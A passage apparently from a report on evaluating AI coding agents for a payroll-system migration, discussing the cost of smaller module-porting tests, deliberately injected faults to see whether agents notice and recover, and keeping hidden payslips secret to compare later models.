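Small tasks are cheaper still. At the payroll system's price of about 43 cents a line, the model could port 100 separate modules of 5,000 lines for a little over $210,000. That would be enough to compare models, find out which kinds of rules they miss, and check their forecasts. Such a test would probably underestimate the risk of disaster, because a mistake in a separate module has few connections through which to spread.

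Evaluators can also deliberately introduce problems into a copy of the payroll system. They could remove a month's tax codes, damage some employee records or change the bank's file format halfway through the work, then see whether the agents notice the problem, report it and recover. These tests would show how agents handle rare problems but not how often such problems occur. To know whether any of the cheaper tests are useful, evaluators would have to check whether the results predict what happens in the full migrations.

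The payroll trial takes eight months to reach everyone and another six to count regressions. By then, newer models will have replaced the one in the test. The evaluators can publish the early results first. If they keep the hidden payslips secret, they can give the coding work to each new model and compare the scores. The slower steps depend more on the employer, so their results may stay useful for longer.
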